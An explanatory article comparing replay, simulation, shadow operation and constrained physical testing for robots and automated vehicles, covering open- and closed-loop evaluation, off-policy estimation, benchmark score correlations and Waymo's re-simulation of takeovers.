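# Choosing Between Replay, Simulation, Shadow Operation and Constrained Physical Testing for Robots and Automated Vehicles

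## What an evaluation question contains and how the four test methods differ

Developers of robots and automated vehicles have to find out how the software that controls them behaves before people share a road, a kitchen or a warehouse aisle with these machines. They have four main test methods. In replay, developers feed the software recorded sensor data or recorded traffic and score its outputs. In simulation, the software controls a modelled machine in a modelled world. In shadow operation, also called shadow mode or silent testing, the software runs on live sensor data while a person or another system controls the machine. In constrained physical testing, the software controls real hardware under supervision or with limits on place, speed, force or objects.

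The thing under test is usually a policy, the program that turns what a machine senses into actions. Today it is most often a trained model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving policy as a learned mapping from inputs such as camera images, laser scans, maps and route commands to outputs such as steering, throttle or a planned path. A policy for a robot arm maps camera images and joint positions to movements of the arm and gripper. Many driving systems have separate modules for perception, localisation, planning and control, so testers can examine each one alone. However, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that performance on these sub-tasks does not translate directly into driving performance.

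### From a vague question to an answerable one

No test can establish whether a robot is safe. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed only nine practitioners, at nine companies in six countries, and found no generally effective way of deciding when an automated vehicle is "safe enough". The practitioners did know how to plan a particular test, starting from the function, its requirements, the conditions of use and the decision they had to make. Two of them explained that parking and highway driving need different scenarios, test environments and criteria.

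An evaluation question is one precise enough for a test to answer. It names the version of the system, the conditions, the measure, the comparison and the decision that hangs on the result. Take an imaginary wheeled robot with one arm, which is to fetch boxes in a warehouse where people walk about. "Is it safe?" might become:

- Does version 12 of the person detector overlook fewer people than version 11, in dim aisles on the night shift, so that the team should build on it?
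- Does version 5 of the route planner cause fewer collisions per thousand aisle crossings than version 4, with up to four people walking nearby, so that it may go on to trials on the real robot?
- Does the complete robot, with software release 2.0 and its present gripper, keep every contact with a dummy hand at the packing table below the force limit in the site's safety plan, so that the fence around the table can come down?

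Recordings from the night shift could answer much of the question about overlooked people. Collisions at a crossing depend on how the robot and the walkers respond to each other, which a recording cannot reproduce. To determine the force of a contact, the team needs the real gripper or very good grounds for trusting a model of it. Each step from a test result to a claim depends on premises like these.

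The version includes the policy's name, the form in which it is deployed and the computer it runs on. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees reported that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it to fit the vehicle's own computer, where delays and memory limits begin to matter. A result from a developer's workstation therefore applies to a slightly different system from the one in the vehicle.

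Operating conditions are the places, weather, objects, people and tasks that the makers intend the system to handle. In driving, they are called the operational design domain. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) list what the normal case assumes: clear road markings, no temporary construction sites, other road users who obey the rules, and working brakes and tyres. A good result under those conditions doesn't show how the system would handle a lane closure.

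Within the operating conditions, testers work with scenarios, which describe the surroundings, the people and objects in them, and how they behave over time. One scenario might be a wet junction at dusk with an oncoming van that turns without signalling. Li and colleagues add a checker, which they call an oracle, that passes or fails the system on each property of interest. They warn that its verdict can be wrong in two ways. If a tester makes another car cut in so late that no braking could avoid a crash, the result is a false rejection, and testers learn nothing about the software from it. If the tested car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without changing how it drives, the result can be a false acceptance, because the car passes whether it drives well or recklessly.

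The most common measure in robot manipulation is the success rate, the number of successful trials divided by all trials. For example, 45 successes in 50 attempts make 90%. The rate depends on what the testers count as success, which tasks they include and how many trials they run. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials. The mix of tasks can decide a ranking. The website Understanding Robots examined a case from autumn 2026, when OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulation leaderboard of RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 robot tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise manipulation, at which specialised robot models were better. A couple more tasks of the kind Astra found hard might have put another model on top. The question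 of which model is best at robotics was too vague for that average to answer, and a model other than Astra would have been the better choice for a specific task such as inserting tubes into a rack.

The comparison may be with an earlier version, a fixed limit or the people who do the job now. One interviewee in Song and colleagues' study treated predefined certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as the more demanding reference. The decision determines how serious a wrong answer would be. Adopting a poor detector for a month of development wastes a month, while removing the fence too early may injure someone.

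### Open and closed loop

A test is open loop if the system's actions do not affect what it senses next. It is closed loop if they do.

Suppose a driving policy steers slightly too far to the left. In replay, the next image still comes from the recording, in which a human driver kept to the middle of the lane, so the test registers a small error and the recorded drive continues unchanged. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the road from further left. If the policy learned only from drivers who kept to the middle, it has seen no examples of how to return there, and its next action may be worse. Tampuu and colleagues describe this problem as distribution shift, in which the policy's own driving leads it into situations that its training data did not contain.

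In this way, small errors can grow into a collision that no open-loop score predicted. Guan and colleagues give further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Open-loop scoring often penalises a sound alternative, for instance when the human driver waited behind a cyclist and the policy would have overtaken with plenty of room. Recorded road users do not respond to the tested car. Closed-loop results depend on factors that may be missing from a recording, such as the simulator's physics and the controller that turns a planned path into steering.

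*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, scored two driving planners in open-loop replay and then in closed-loop runs in CARLA, a driving simulator that responds to the path a planner chooses. CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. The planners' scores differed by only 0.02, but one planner made more progress and the other drove more safely. Replay could not have revealed this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets along the route. The benchmark's real highway recordings could not be used for closed-loop runs.

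Researchers usually use a correlation coefficient, r, to measure how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop scores. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear link) to 1 (both rise together). The coefficient can be high even when the predictions are off by a constant amount. For example, if three policies succeed in 30, 50 and 70% of real trials and a simulator gives 50, 70 and 90%, r is exactly 1 although every simulated figure is 20 percentage points too high.

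Such a simulator would rank the three policies correctly but would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the best one succeeds at least 80% of the time.

Tampuu and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Codevilla and colleagues scored 45 driving models in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The mean squared difference between a model's actions and the human driver's, a standard open-loop measure, correlated only weakly (0.39) with the closed-loop success rate. Three other open-loop measures, including the mean absolute difference, had correlations above 0.6. Those models are now old, but Guan and colleagues review newer work with similar findings. Open-loop scores that take safety into account can track closed-loop results better than distance from the human driver's path does, although some pairs of systems still rank in the opposite order in closed-loop tests.

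### The four methods side by side

The four test methods differ in who controls the machine, whether the world responds to the system under test, and whether that world is recorded, modelled or real.

| Test method | The world | Who controls the machine | Does the world respond to the system under test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded | The incumbent did, when the recording was made | No (open loop) |
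| Simulation | Modelled | The system under test controls a modelled machine | Yes (closed loop) |
| Shadow operation | Real and live | The incumbent | No (open loop) |
| Constrained physical testing | Real, under limits | The system under test, often with a person ready to take over | Yes (closed loop) |

The incumbent is the human or system in control while another system is tested on recordings or in shadow operation. Its actions affect all the input the tested system receives. If a careful driver slows down well before a crossing, the software running in the background never receives input from a full-speed approach to that crossing.

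Shadow operation and replay share this limit, but shadow operation runs on live data, usually on the machine's own computers. Terms vary in the literature. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) classifies shadow mode as "virtual testing", which makes sense in that the tested software does not control the car, but the world around the car is real. Replay can be mistaken for physical testing because its recorded images come from reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) points out that processing such images is different from a new physical run.

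Regulators divide tests differently, by where they take place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of a proposed UN regulation on automated driving, lists virtual, track and real-world testing. These settings differ in how much the tester can control events, and Li and colleagues rank simulation highest, then closed courses, then public roads. But dividing tests by place groups public-road tests in which the system drives the car with those in which it only computes in the background, and the two support quite different conclusions.

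The methods also differ in how much time and work they take. People usually have to reset a real robot and its task after every trial. Understanding Robots reports that when the start-up Pantograph compared two models on six robots, 160 trials took a day and a half. A simulation is far easier to run once it is built, but somebody first has to model the friction, masses and contact behaviour correctly.

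### What lies between the methods, and beyond them

Many real test set-ups don't fit neatly into one row of the table. *DriveE2E (2025)*, a driving benchmark, moves the other road users along recorded paths while giving the tested car simulated views that change as it moves. The loop is closed for the car because its actions affect what it senses. But the other drivers would keep following their recorded paths even if it stopped in front of them.

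A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects real hardware, such as the vehicle's control computer, to simulated inputs. It is still simulation because the surroundings are modelled and respond to the system. Using real hardware lets testers find delays and hardware faults that, according to one of Song and colleagues' interviewees, software simulation cannot expose. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses a whole real vehicle in partly or fully virtual surroundings.

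Mixed reality combines physical motion with virtual people, vehicles or other stimuli. On a test track, for example, a real car can brake for a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor data. This provides physical evidence of the car's braking distance, but does not show whether the car would have detected a real pedestrian in the rain.

*Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a more elaborate arrangement, in which a real automated shuttle bus on a test bench and a real person on a stationary bicycle meet in a virtual world. The shuttle responds to the cyclist's gestures through its camera input, and the cyclist watches the shuttle and reacts. To check the arrangement, the researchers ran three manoeuvres (a straight drive with a stop, a circle and a double lane change) on both the test bench and a proving ground, then compared the shuttle's paths.

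Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, warn that labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" do not specify which parts are real. They therefore describe a set-up by six components, each of which may be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, localisation, the vehicle's physical motion, and the computer with its driving software. Checking each component gives a better description of a test than its name does. The same caution applies to small model cars with real sensors and motors. These cars allow physical closed-loop tests at low cost, but a result on one of them does not by itself carry over to a full-size vehicle.

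Limited live release is a step beyond the four methods. The system does its actual job for actual users, but in a restricted area or with a small fleet. One company representative in Song and colleagues' study described release in stages, with mileage targets for each. Such a release often produces the most realistic evidence available, but the earlier tests must first support the decision to release. The UN rules reported by UN News (2026) also require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after deployment.

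### One vehicle, several methods

EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich, is an example of a single vehicle that moves from one test method to another. *EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes its four driving modes.

In series mode, the research equipment has no power and no connection to the van's own sensors or controls, so EDGAR is an ordinary van. In measurement driving, a person drives with the added sensors and computers on but electronically disconnected from the steering, throttle and brakes. The team can record data for later replay or run its software in shadow operation, which it calls ghost mode.

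Autonomous mode restores those connections. The software now steers, accelerates and brakes on public roads, within limits on speed, acceleration and steering rate, and a safety driver can override it at any time. High-dynamic mode removes the software limits on acceleration and allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but only in testing areas. Both modes are constrained physical testing, although the main constraint in high-dynamic mode is where the van can drive.

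The team also tests the van's software indoors on a hardware-in-the-loop rig with the same types of computer, network switch and clock as the van. A separate server supplies simulated sensor data and a model of how the van moves. New software first goes through small functional tests, two-dimensional simulations and replayed scenarios. The complete software then runs in closed loop in a three-dimensional simulated world before the team tests it on the road. On the road, the team looks for situations at the edge of what the software can handle rather than aiming for long drives without a takeover. When something abnormal happens, the team turns the recording into a new simulation scenario.

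## Replay: testing on recorded data

A replay test starts with a log, the time-stamped recording of a drive or of a robot at work. The log contains sensor data, such as camera images, laser scans and joint positions, and usually also the actions of the person or software in control. Testers feed the sensor data to the new version of the software in the original order, store its outputs and compare them with a reference. For a detector, the reference is a set of labels that show where each person and vehicle really was. For a planner, it is normally the path taken in the recording. After a software update, the outputs of the previous version can serve as the reference.

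Applied Intuition's blog post *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) describes a typical case. A test car approaches the end of a traffic jam too fast, and the safety driver brakes. Engineers replay the log, see that the car was closing in on a stopped vehicle, and compare the perception software's reported positions with hand-labelled ones. After fixing the fault, they run the updated software on the same few seconds. The company recommends this kind of replay only for perception and localisation, because a recording cannot respond to a different plan. The reasoning is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the closed-loop alternative as well as replay tools.

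### Questions that a recording can answer

Suppose the warehouse robot's night-shift recordings contain 500 labelled people. Version 11 of the detector misses 40 of them and version 12 misses 30. Both versions received exactly the same images, so the improvement cannot come from an easier night. The team can also compare the results person by person. Perhaps both versions missed 22 people, only version 11 missed another 18, and only version 12 missed another 8. The last eight are worth examining because, if all of them were crouching, version 12 has a new fault that the better total doesn't show.

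Replay is just as useful for checking that outputs stay the same when they should. Suppose engineers move a planner to a cheaper computer. They feed the same log to both set-ups, and any difference in the outputs comes from the move, provided the software always gives the same output for the same input. They can quickly check this condition by running the old set-up twice. Timing is a common cause of differences, because software on a slow machine can fall behind the recording and respond late, by a different amount on each run.

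Many robotics laboratories want a trained model, rather than a person, to judge whether a robot completed its task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and evaluation methods for robots, points out that recorded episodes with known outcomes can show whether such a model is reliable before it replaces people.

These answers hold for the views in the log. If a new planner drives closer to the shelves than the old one, the camera will capture images that aren't in the log, and the detector's score may not apply to them.

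### When the tested car leaves the recorded path

In one example, a recorded car travels at 15 m/s with another car 8 m behind it at the same speed. A new planner, starting from the same place, chooses 13 m/s. The table gives each car's position along the road, measured from the recorded car's rear bumper at the start. The position of the car behind is that of its front bumper.

| Time | Recorded car | Car under the new planner | Recorded car behind | Gap to the car behind |
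|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | −8 m | 8 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 26 m | 22 m | 4 m |
| 4 s | 60 m | 52 m | 52 m | 0 m |
| 5 s | 75 m | 65 m | 67 m | overlap of 2 m |

After five seconds, the new planner's car is 10 m behind where the recorded car was, and the car behind has "hit" it. A real driver would have eased off the accelerator, but the following car repeats its recorded motion because nobody was in the way when the log was made. The tester can't discard all such collisions, because a car that slows for no good reason may well be hit from behind on a real road, and the recording doesn't show which collisions would really have happened.

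In a plain replay, the planner's input is wrong too. After five seconds, it receives the view from 75 m down the road, although the car would have reached only 65 m under the planner's control. If a pedestrian crossing lies between those points, the planner has to decide what to do about a crossing that the recorded car has already passed.

Replay can also make aggressive driving look safer than it is. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lane change that narrowly cuts in front of another car. The manoeuvre looks safe in replay because the other driver carries on as recorded, but in reality that driver might brake hard or swerve. Because replay is too harsh on some careful driving and too lenient on some aggressive driving, testers cannot correct the result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

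### Small errors and good alternatives

A car that points one degree too far left at 15 m/s drifts sideways by about 26 cm per second, so it is a metre off course after four seconds unless the policy corrects it. Replay can show the one-degree error repeatedly but not the resulting drift, because the recorded car stays on its original path. Ordinary logs also contain few examples of cars recovering from such drift.

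Teams can record more examples of drivers correcting a car's course. Tampuu and colleagues describe a technique in which the recording system disturbs the driver's steering, so that the driver has to bring the car back. They note that this may be too dangerous on real roads.

Small timing errors can grow in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly. It loses only a little progress over four seconds, but over a whole route it might miss a green light, wait through the red phase, fall behind schedule and run out of time. They offer this "snowball effect" as a possible explanation for disagreements between open-loop and closed-loop scores, but they do not test it.

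A score that measures distance from the incumbent's path can penalise a sound alternative and can even favour a bad one. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest mean squared error runs straight into the obstacle. The score also captures little about how a car moves. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the example of two paths at a similar distance from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless braking and acceleration.

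The choice of recordings can make an imitation score nearly meaningless. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024) on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. A simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and no images, matched the best open-loop results of its time. Most driving in nuScenes is straightforward, so predicting that the car will continue as before is usually a good guess. On the busy junctions of *DriveE2E*, a similar network called AD-MLP was off by 8.36 m on average, while three planners that used camera images were off by about a metre. AD-MLP also had the second-lowest closed-loop driving score and completed only 1% of its routes successfully.

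Varied recordings can thus expose a very poor planner, but they are less useful for choosing among good ones. In the same experiment, the planner VAD had the smallest error, 0.89 m, and completed 35% of routes, while UniAD had a larger error, 1.08 m, and completed 47%.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's data

Imitation scores measure how closely a new policy follows the old one. Off-policy evaluation is more useful because it estimates how well the new policy would have done, based on what happened when the old one acted. The standard method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did.

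The simplest case is a single decision. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a system that decides, for instance, which article a news website should show. For every decision, it logs the situation *x*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the probability *p* with which the old policy chose that action. For a new policy π and *N* logged decisions, the estimate is

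estimated reward of π = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[π(*x*) = *a*] × *r*/*p*

The sum runs over all logged decisions. The bracket is 1 if the new policy would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot tried to pick up 1,000 boxes, choosing at random between gripping from above (80% of the time) and from the side (20%). It gripped about 200 from the side, and 150 of those grips succeeded. To estimate the success rate of a new policy that always grips from the side, testers give grips from above zero weight and divide each side-grip success by 0.2, so that it counts as five. Averaged over all 1,000 boxes, this gives 150 × 5/1,000 = 75%.

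The method works only if the log contains the correct probabilities, recorded when the decision was made, and the action that the policy itself chose. On one website that Agarwal and colleagues worked with, editors sometimes overrode the software, and typical logging systems stored only the editors' choice. A safety driver's intervention could corrupt a driving log in the same way. The old policy must also have tried every action that the new one might take. If the robot never gripped from the side, its log can't show how often a side grip works, however much data it contains.

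Rare actions are nearly as bad. If the robot had gripped from the side only 1% of the time, the log would hold about ten such attempts, each with a weight of 100. One more or one fewer success would shift the estimate by ten percentage points. In Agarwal and colleagues' error bound, halving the smallest action probability raises the bound as much as discarding half the log.

Driving and manipulation consist of many decisions in a row, and the weights multiply. For a whole recording, testers divide the new policy's probability of each action by the old policy's, and take the product of these ratios over all steps:

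weight of a recording = (new/old at step 1) × (new/old at step 2) × … × (new/old at step *T*)

They then multiply each recording's outcome by its weight and average the results. If the ratio is 1.2 at every step, the weight after 50 steps, or five seconds at ten decisions per second, is 1.2⁵⁰, which is about 9,100. If the ratio is 0.8 at every step, the weight is about 0.00001. The weights average 1 in the long run, so a few are enormous and a great many are close to zero. If one successful recording in a set of 1,000 has a weight of 9,100, it alone produces an estimated success rate of 910%. The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its errors would cancel out over endless repetitions of the whole exercise, but a team with one log gets only one estimate, which may be far off.

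Logs of human driving fail even the first condition, because nobody knows the probability with which a person chose a steering angle. A policy that always gives the same output for the same input is also a problem, because the log contains no data on the alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues solve this by making the old policy occasionally choose at random. Showing the wrong article on a website does little harm, but on a public road only small and carefully limited variations are defensible, so the log is only useful for judging policies that drive much like the old one.

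Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid the product of ratios. *RoboFQE* (2026) uses value-based evaluation for robot policies that work from camera images. A model learns to estimate the total future reward from a given situation and action. It is trained on single recorded steps to make its estimate before each step equal the reward at that step plus its estimate for what the new policy would do next. This keeps the weights from exploding, and the method can use demonstrations by human operators. However, the estimate now depends on a trained model, which may be wrong about actions missing from the data.

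The way recordings end can also distort such estimates. In many robot logs, the only reward comes at the moment of success. If a recording stops while a robot arm is still reaching for a cup, it looks the same as a failure, and the model's estimates come out too low. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) restates the evaluation problem in a way that reduces this bias. Its tests covered two simulated manipulation tasks and one on real hardware.

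According to the survey *Physical AI*, off-policy estimates improve when the old and new policies are similar. On AntMaze, a set of simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, only importance sampling consistently ranked policies better than chance. The survey recommends off-policy evaluation for choosing which policies to test further, not for validating behaviour absent from the log.

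### Can better scores make up for the missing loop?

In driving, the most popular remedy is to replace distance from the human path with a score for safety and progress. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real driving logs, takes a planner's path for the next four seconds, calculates how a car would follow it, and compares the result with the map and the recorded movements of other road users. The planner receives no new images during those four seconds. Wang and colleagues give the formula for the aggregate score:

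score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP)/12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A path that gets 0.8 for progress and 1 for everything else scores 11/12, or about 0.92.

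Wang and colleagues tested whether this score predicts closed-loop driving by comparing it with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator with traffic that responds to the tested car. Bench2Drive's driving score again combines route completion with penalties, multiplying the completion percentage by 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, for example, and by 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but does both scores 42 out of 100.

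The researchers ran no new tests. They gathered published results for 15 planners and found complete data for eight.

| Planner | NAVSIM: aggregate | NAVSIM: no at-fault collision | NAVSIM: progress | Bench2Drive: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
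| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

Spearman's rank correlation, which is like the coefficient *r* but compares only the order of the planners, was 0.90 for the aggregate score, 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision measure. The aggregate score ranked 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order as Bench2Drive. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swapped first and second place. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, behind Hydra-NeXt and VADv2.

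Seven of the eight planners scored between 97.8 and 98.6 on the collision measure, so it could hardly separate them. The low figure for collisions therefore does not mean that collisions are unimportant.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises as driving too slowly. The table only weakly supports this explanation. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt or VADv2, the two planners that overtook it in the rankings. The scores in the table also come from a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score.

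Eight planners are also too few to show whether progress is a better predictor than the collision measure. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, and of about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.45. The planners differ in their sensors, networks and training data as well. A single planner's driving score also varies by around 5 points from run to run, which is more than the difference between the scores of Hydra-NeXt and VADv2.

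For comparison, the team tested the older measure, distance from the human path, on seven planners under slightly different Bench2Drive rules. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, but the seven pairs of figures they print give about −0.14. A good measure would have a correlation close to −1, because a smaller distance should go with a higher score. By either figure, distance was a poor guide to driving score. UniAD, for example, had the smallest distance and the second-worst score.

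Comparisons within one family of planners may be more reliable. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as one type of model grew larger. The relationship did not hold across different types of model.

Bench2Drive is a simulator, so even a perfect correlation would only show that NAVSIM predicts another artificial test. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of Bench2Drive's rules, questions whether the benchmark's comfort check still measures what its designers intended, because the check came from a different kind of test.

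### What happens when developers train for the score

Many developers now use NAVSIM's score to train their planners as well as to test them. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the score's value as evidence. The original score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They constructed 42 pairs of paths that matched in everything the score measures, but one path in each pair ran the wrong way along a lane. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 m against the traffic, and the mean difference in score was 0.00002.

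The same weakness appeared in real planners. Training the smaller version of the ReCogDrive planner to maximise the score raised it from 0.863 to 0.905, but lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802, compliance with the driving direction fell slightly, and the planned paths became more than three times as jittery. The jitter barely affected the score because, before scoring, NAVSIM calculates how a car would follow the path, which smooths out the jitter.

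Training on the score doesn't always do such damage. NoRD, another planner trained on it, also improved on most of the additional measures. Version 2 of NAVSIM has since added measures of driving direction and lane keeping. But Zhu and colleagues found that some gains turned into losses in closed-loop tests when they changed how the simulated car carried out its plans. A team that has trained on a replay score needs a different test to find out whether the driving has improved.

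### Recorded traffic around a simulated car

A more direct remedy is to let the tested car move freely and replay only the recorded traffic. *MixSim* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes replaying real scenarios, without reactions from other road users, as the prevailing way to test self-driving vehicles in simulation. It proposes a method for making the recorded traffic respond.

*DriveE2E* is a recent example of the approach in which the recorded traffic does not react to the planner. It selected 800 scenes from 100 hours of video, filmed by cameras on tall poles at 15 junctions in Beijing. It then rebuilt the junctions in CARLA, placed the recorded traffic in them and gave the planner under test control of one of the cars. The planner's view therefore matches its position, which plain replay cannot achieve.

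The makers left the other road users on their recorded courses for practical reasons. Giving each of them a responsive model would have made large tests too slow, and existing models behave erratically at crowded junctions. The recorded movements are at least real. However, one of the failures the makers illustrate is the collision from the worked example above, in which the planner VAD accelerates too slowly while going straight across a junction and a car behind drives into it. The makers count this as a failure of VAD, and it may be one, but the car behind was following its recorded course and could not brake in response.

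The cameras on poles mattered because most driving logs come from a single car and lack whatever was hidden from it, such as a van behind a bus. When the team removed all road users that the tested car's cameras could not have captured along the original route, VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, but the score of a third planner, TCP, fell from 48.5 to 46.7. Logs from a single car can thus make a test somewhat easier.

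Other researchers alter the recorded sensor data. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, presented UniSim, a system that turns a single log into a simulation by generating new camera and laser data for each position of the car. Once the other road users also respond to the car, the traffic is fully modelled and the test is an ordinary simulation.

### Re-simulation after a takeover

When a safety driver takes over during a road test, nobody learns what the software would have done. To estimate this, re-simulation follows the log up to the takeover and then lets the software continue in a simulated car.

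In the design Applied Intuition describes, the perception software first turns the raw recording into a list of road users. The planning software then drives the simulated car among them, while the tool recalculates their positions as seen from that car. Testers can check the set-up on stretches of the log without a takeover, where the simulated car should stay close to the recorded one. According to Applied Intuition's *Log Management Handbook*, the results can become inaccurate once the simulated car strays too far from the log.

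The most detailed published account of the method's use is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven without one. Each time an operator took over, Waymo gave the software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.

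Waymo treated an overlap only as a reason to look more closely. In one example, the car starts to slow down for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator can tell that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so he or she takes over and maintains speed. In the simulation the car brakes, and the vehicle behind, still following its recorded course, drives through it. In such cases, Waymo replaced the other vehicle's recorded course with a model of how a person would brake or swerve after a realistic reaction time.

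More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, in addition to the 18 contacts that really happened. Fourteen of the real contacts were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the Waymo car. Only two of the simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, while 14 were collisions at an angle, mostly with vehicles that turned or crossed. Of the eight most severe events, those in which an airbag went off or would have gone off, five occurred only in simulation. A count of real contacts alone would have missed these five because the operators had prevented them.

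The figure of 29 still depends on Waymo's proprietary models of human reactions. They produce a single response for each situation, but real drivers vary, and reacting half a second later can turn a near miss into a crash. Schwall and colleagues, all Waymo employees, call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

They also chose to simulate each takeover with the software version that was running at the time. The latest version would probably have scored better, but Waymo's engineers had already used those same takeovers to improve it.

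## Simulation: testing in a modelled world

A simulator repeats three steps, often ten or more times per simulated second. First, it computes what the machine's sensors would register in the current state of the modelled world. It then passes these readings to the software under test, which returns an action. Finally, it calculates how the machine and everything around it move during the next fraction of a second, and the next readings are computed from that new state.

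Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a walker 3 m ahead, in a simulator with steps of 0.1 s. If the robot keeps its speed, the next camera image shows the walker from 2.85 m away. If it brakes, the distance shrinks more slowly, and a modelled walker who notices this may decide to cross first. After 20 steps the two runs may have little in common. Any error in the simulator's model also carries over from each step to the next.

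### What the simulator has to get right

The sensor model turns the modelled world into camera images, laser scans or force readings. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* by Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025) collects experience from a three-year project that compared virtual tests with track tests of a Volvo XC90. Experts reported that sensor models may not match the hardware in all weather, and that software can behave differently when the simulated sensors are too perfect. Sensor suppliers are best placed to build accurate models, but they are reluctant to reveal the limits of their products. Only seven people took part in the study's workshop and ten answered its survey, so the study shows which problems occur but not how common they are.

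In a simulation, a motion model determines how the machine responds to commands. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 15 m/s stops in about 14 m. If the real brakes respond 0.2 s after the command, the car travels another 3 m. In a simulator without this delay, a planner that starts to brake 15 m from an obstacle would stop in time, but the real car would hit it. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles to about 28 m, not counting the delay.

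Contact is even harder to simulate, because a small error can turn success into failure. Suppose a gripper presses on both sides of a 2 kg box with 30 N each. The box weighs about 20 N, and friction can hold up to 2 × 30 N × the friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.4 in the simulator, the limit is 24 N and the gripper holds the box, but if the real cardboard has a coefficient of 0.3, the limit is 18 N and the robot drops it.

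The simulator also needs models of other people and vehicles. If simulated drivers always brake promptly, a planner that cuts in aggressively will look safe. If they never react, the test has the same fault as replaying recorded traffic. Developers can train these models on recordings of human driving, but Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, point out that such datasets contain few dangerous situations. The models therefore have the least data on the situations that matter most in a safety test.

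### Hand-built worlds, reconstructed scenes and learned models

In a hand-built physics simulator, engineers specify the shapes, masses, friction and laws of motion. CARLA is such a simulator for driving, and MuJoCo is a common one for robots. Testers can read off the exact position of every object and the force of every contact, which makes it easier to see why a run failed. The typical errors are wrong parameters, simplified contact and images that look cleaner than real ones. Rope, cloth and loose piles are especially difficult to model because they can deform or shift in many ways. More runs make the result more precise but do not correct a wrong parameter, such as friction that is set too high in every run.

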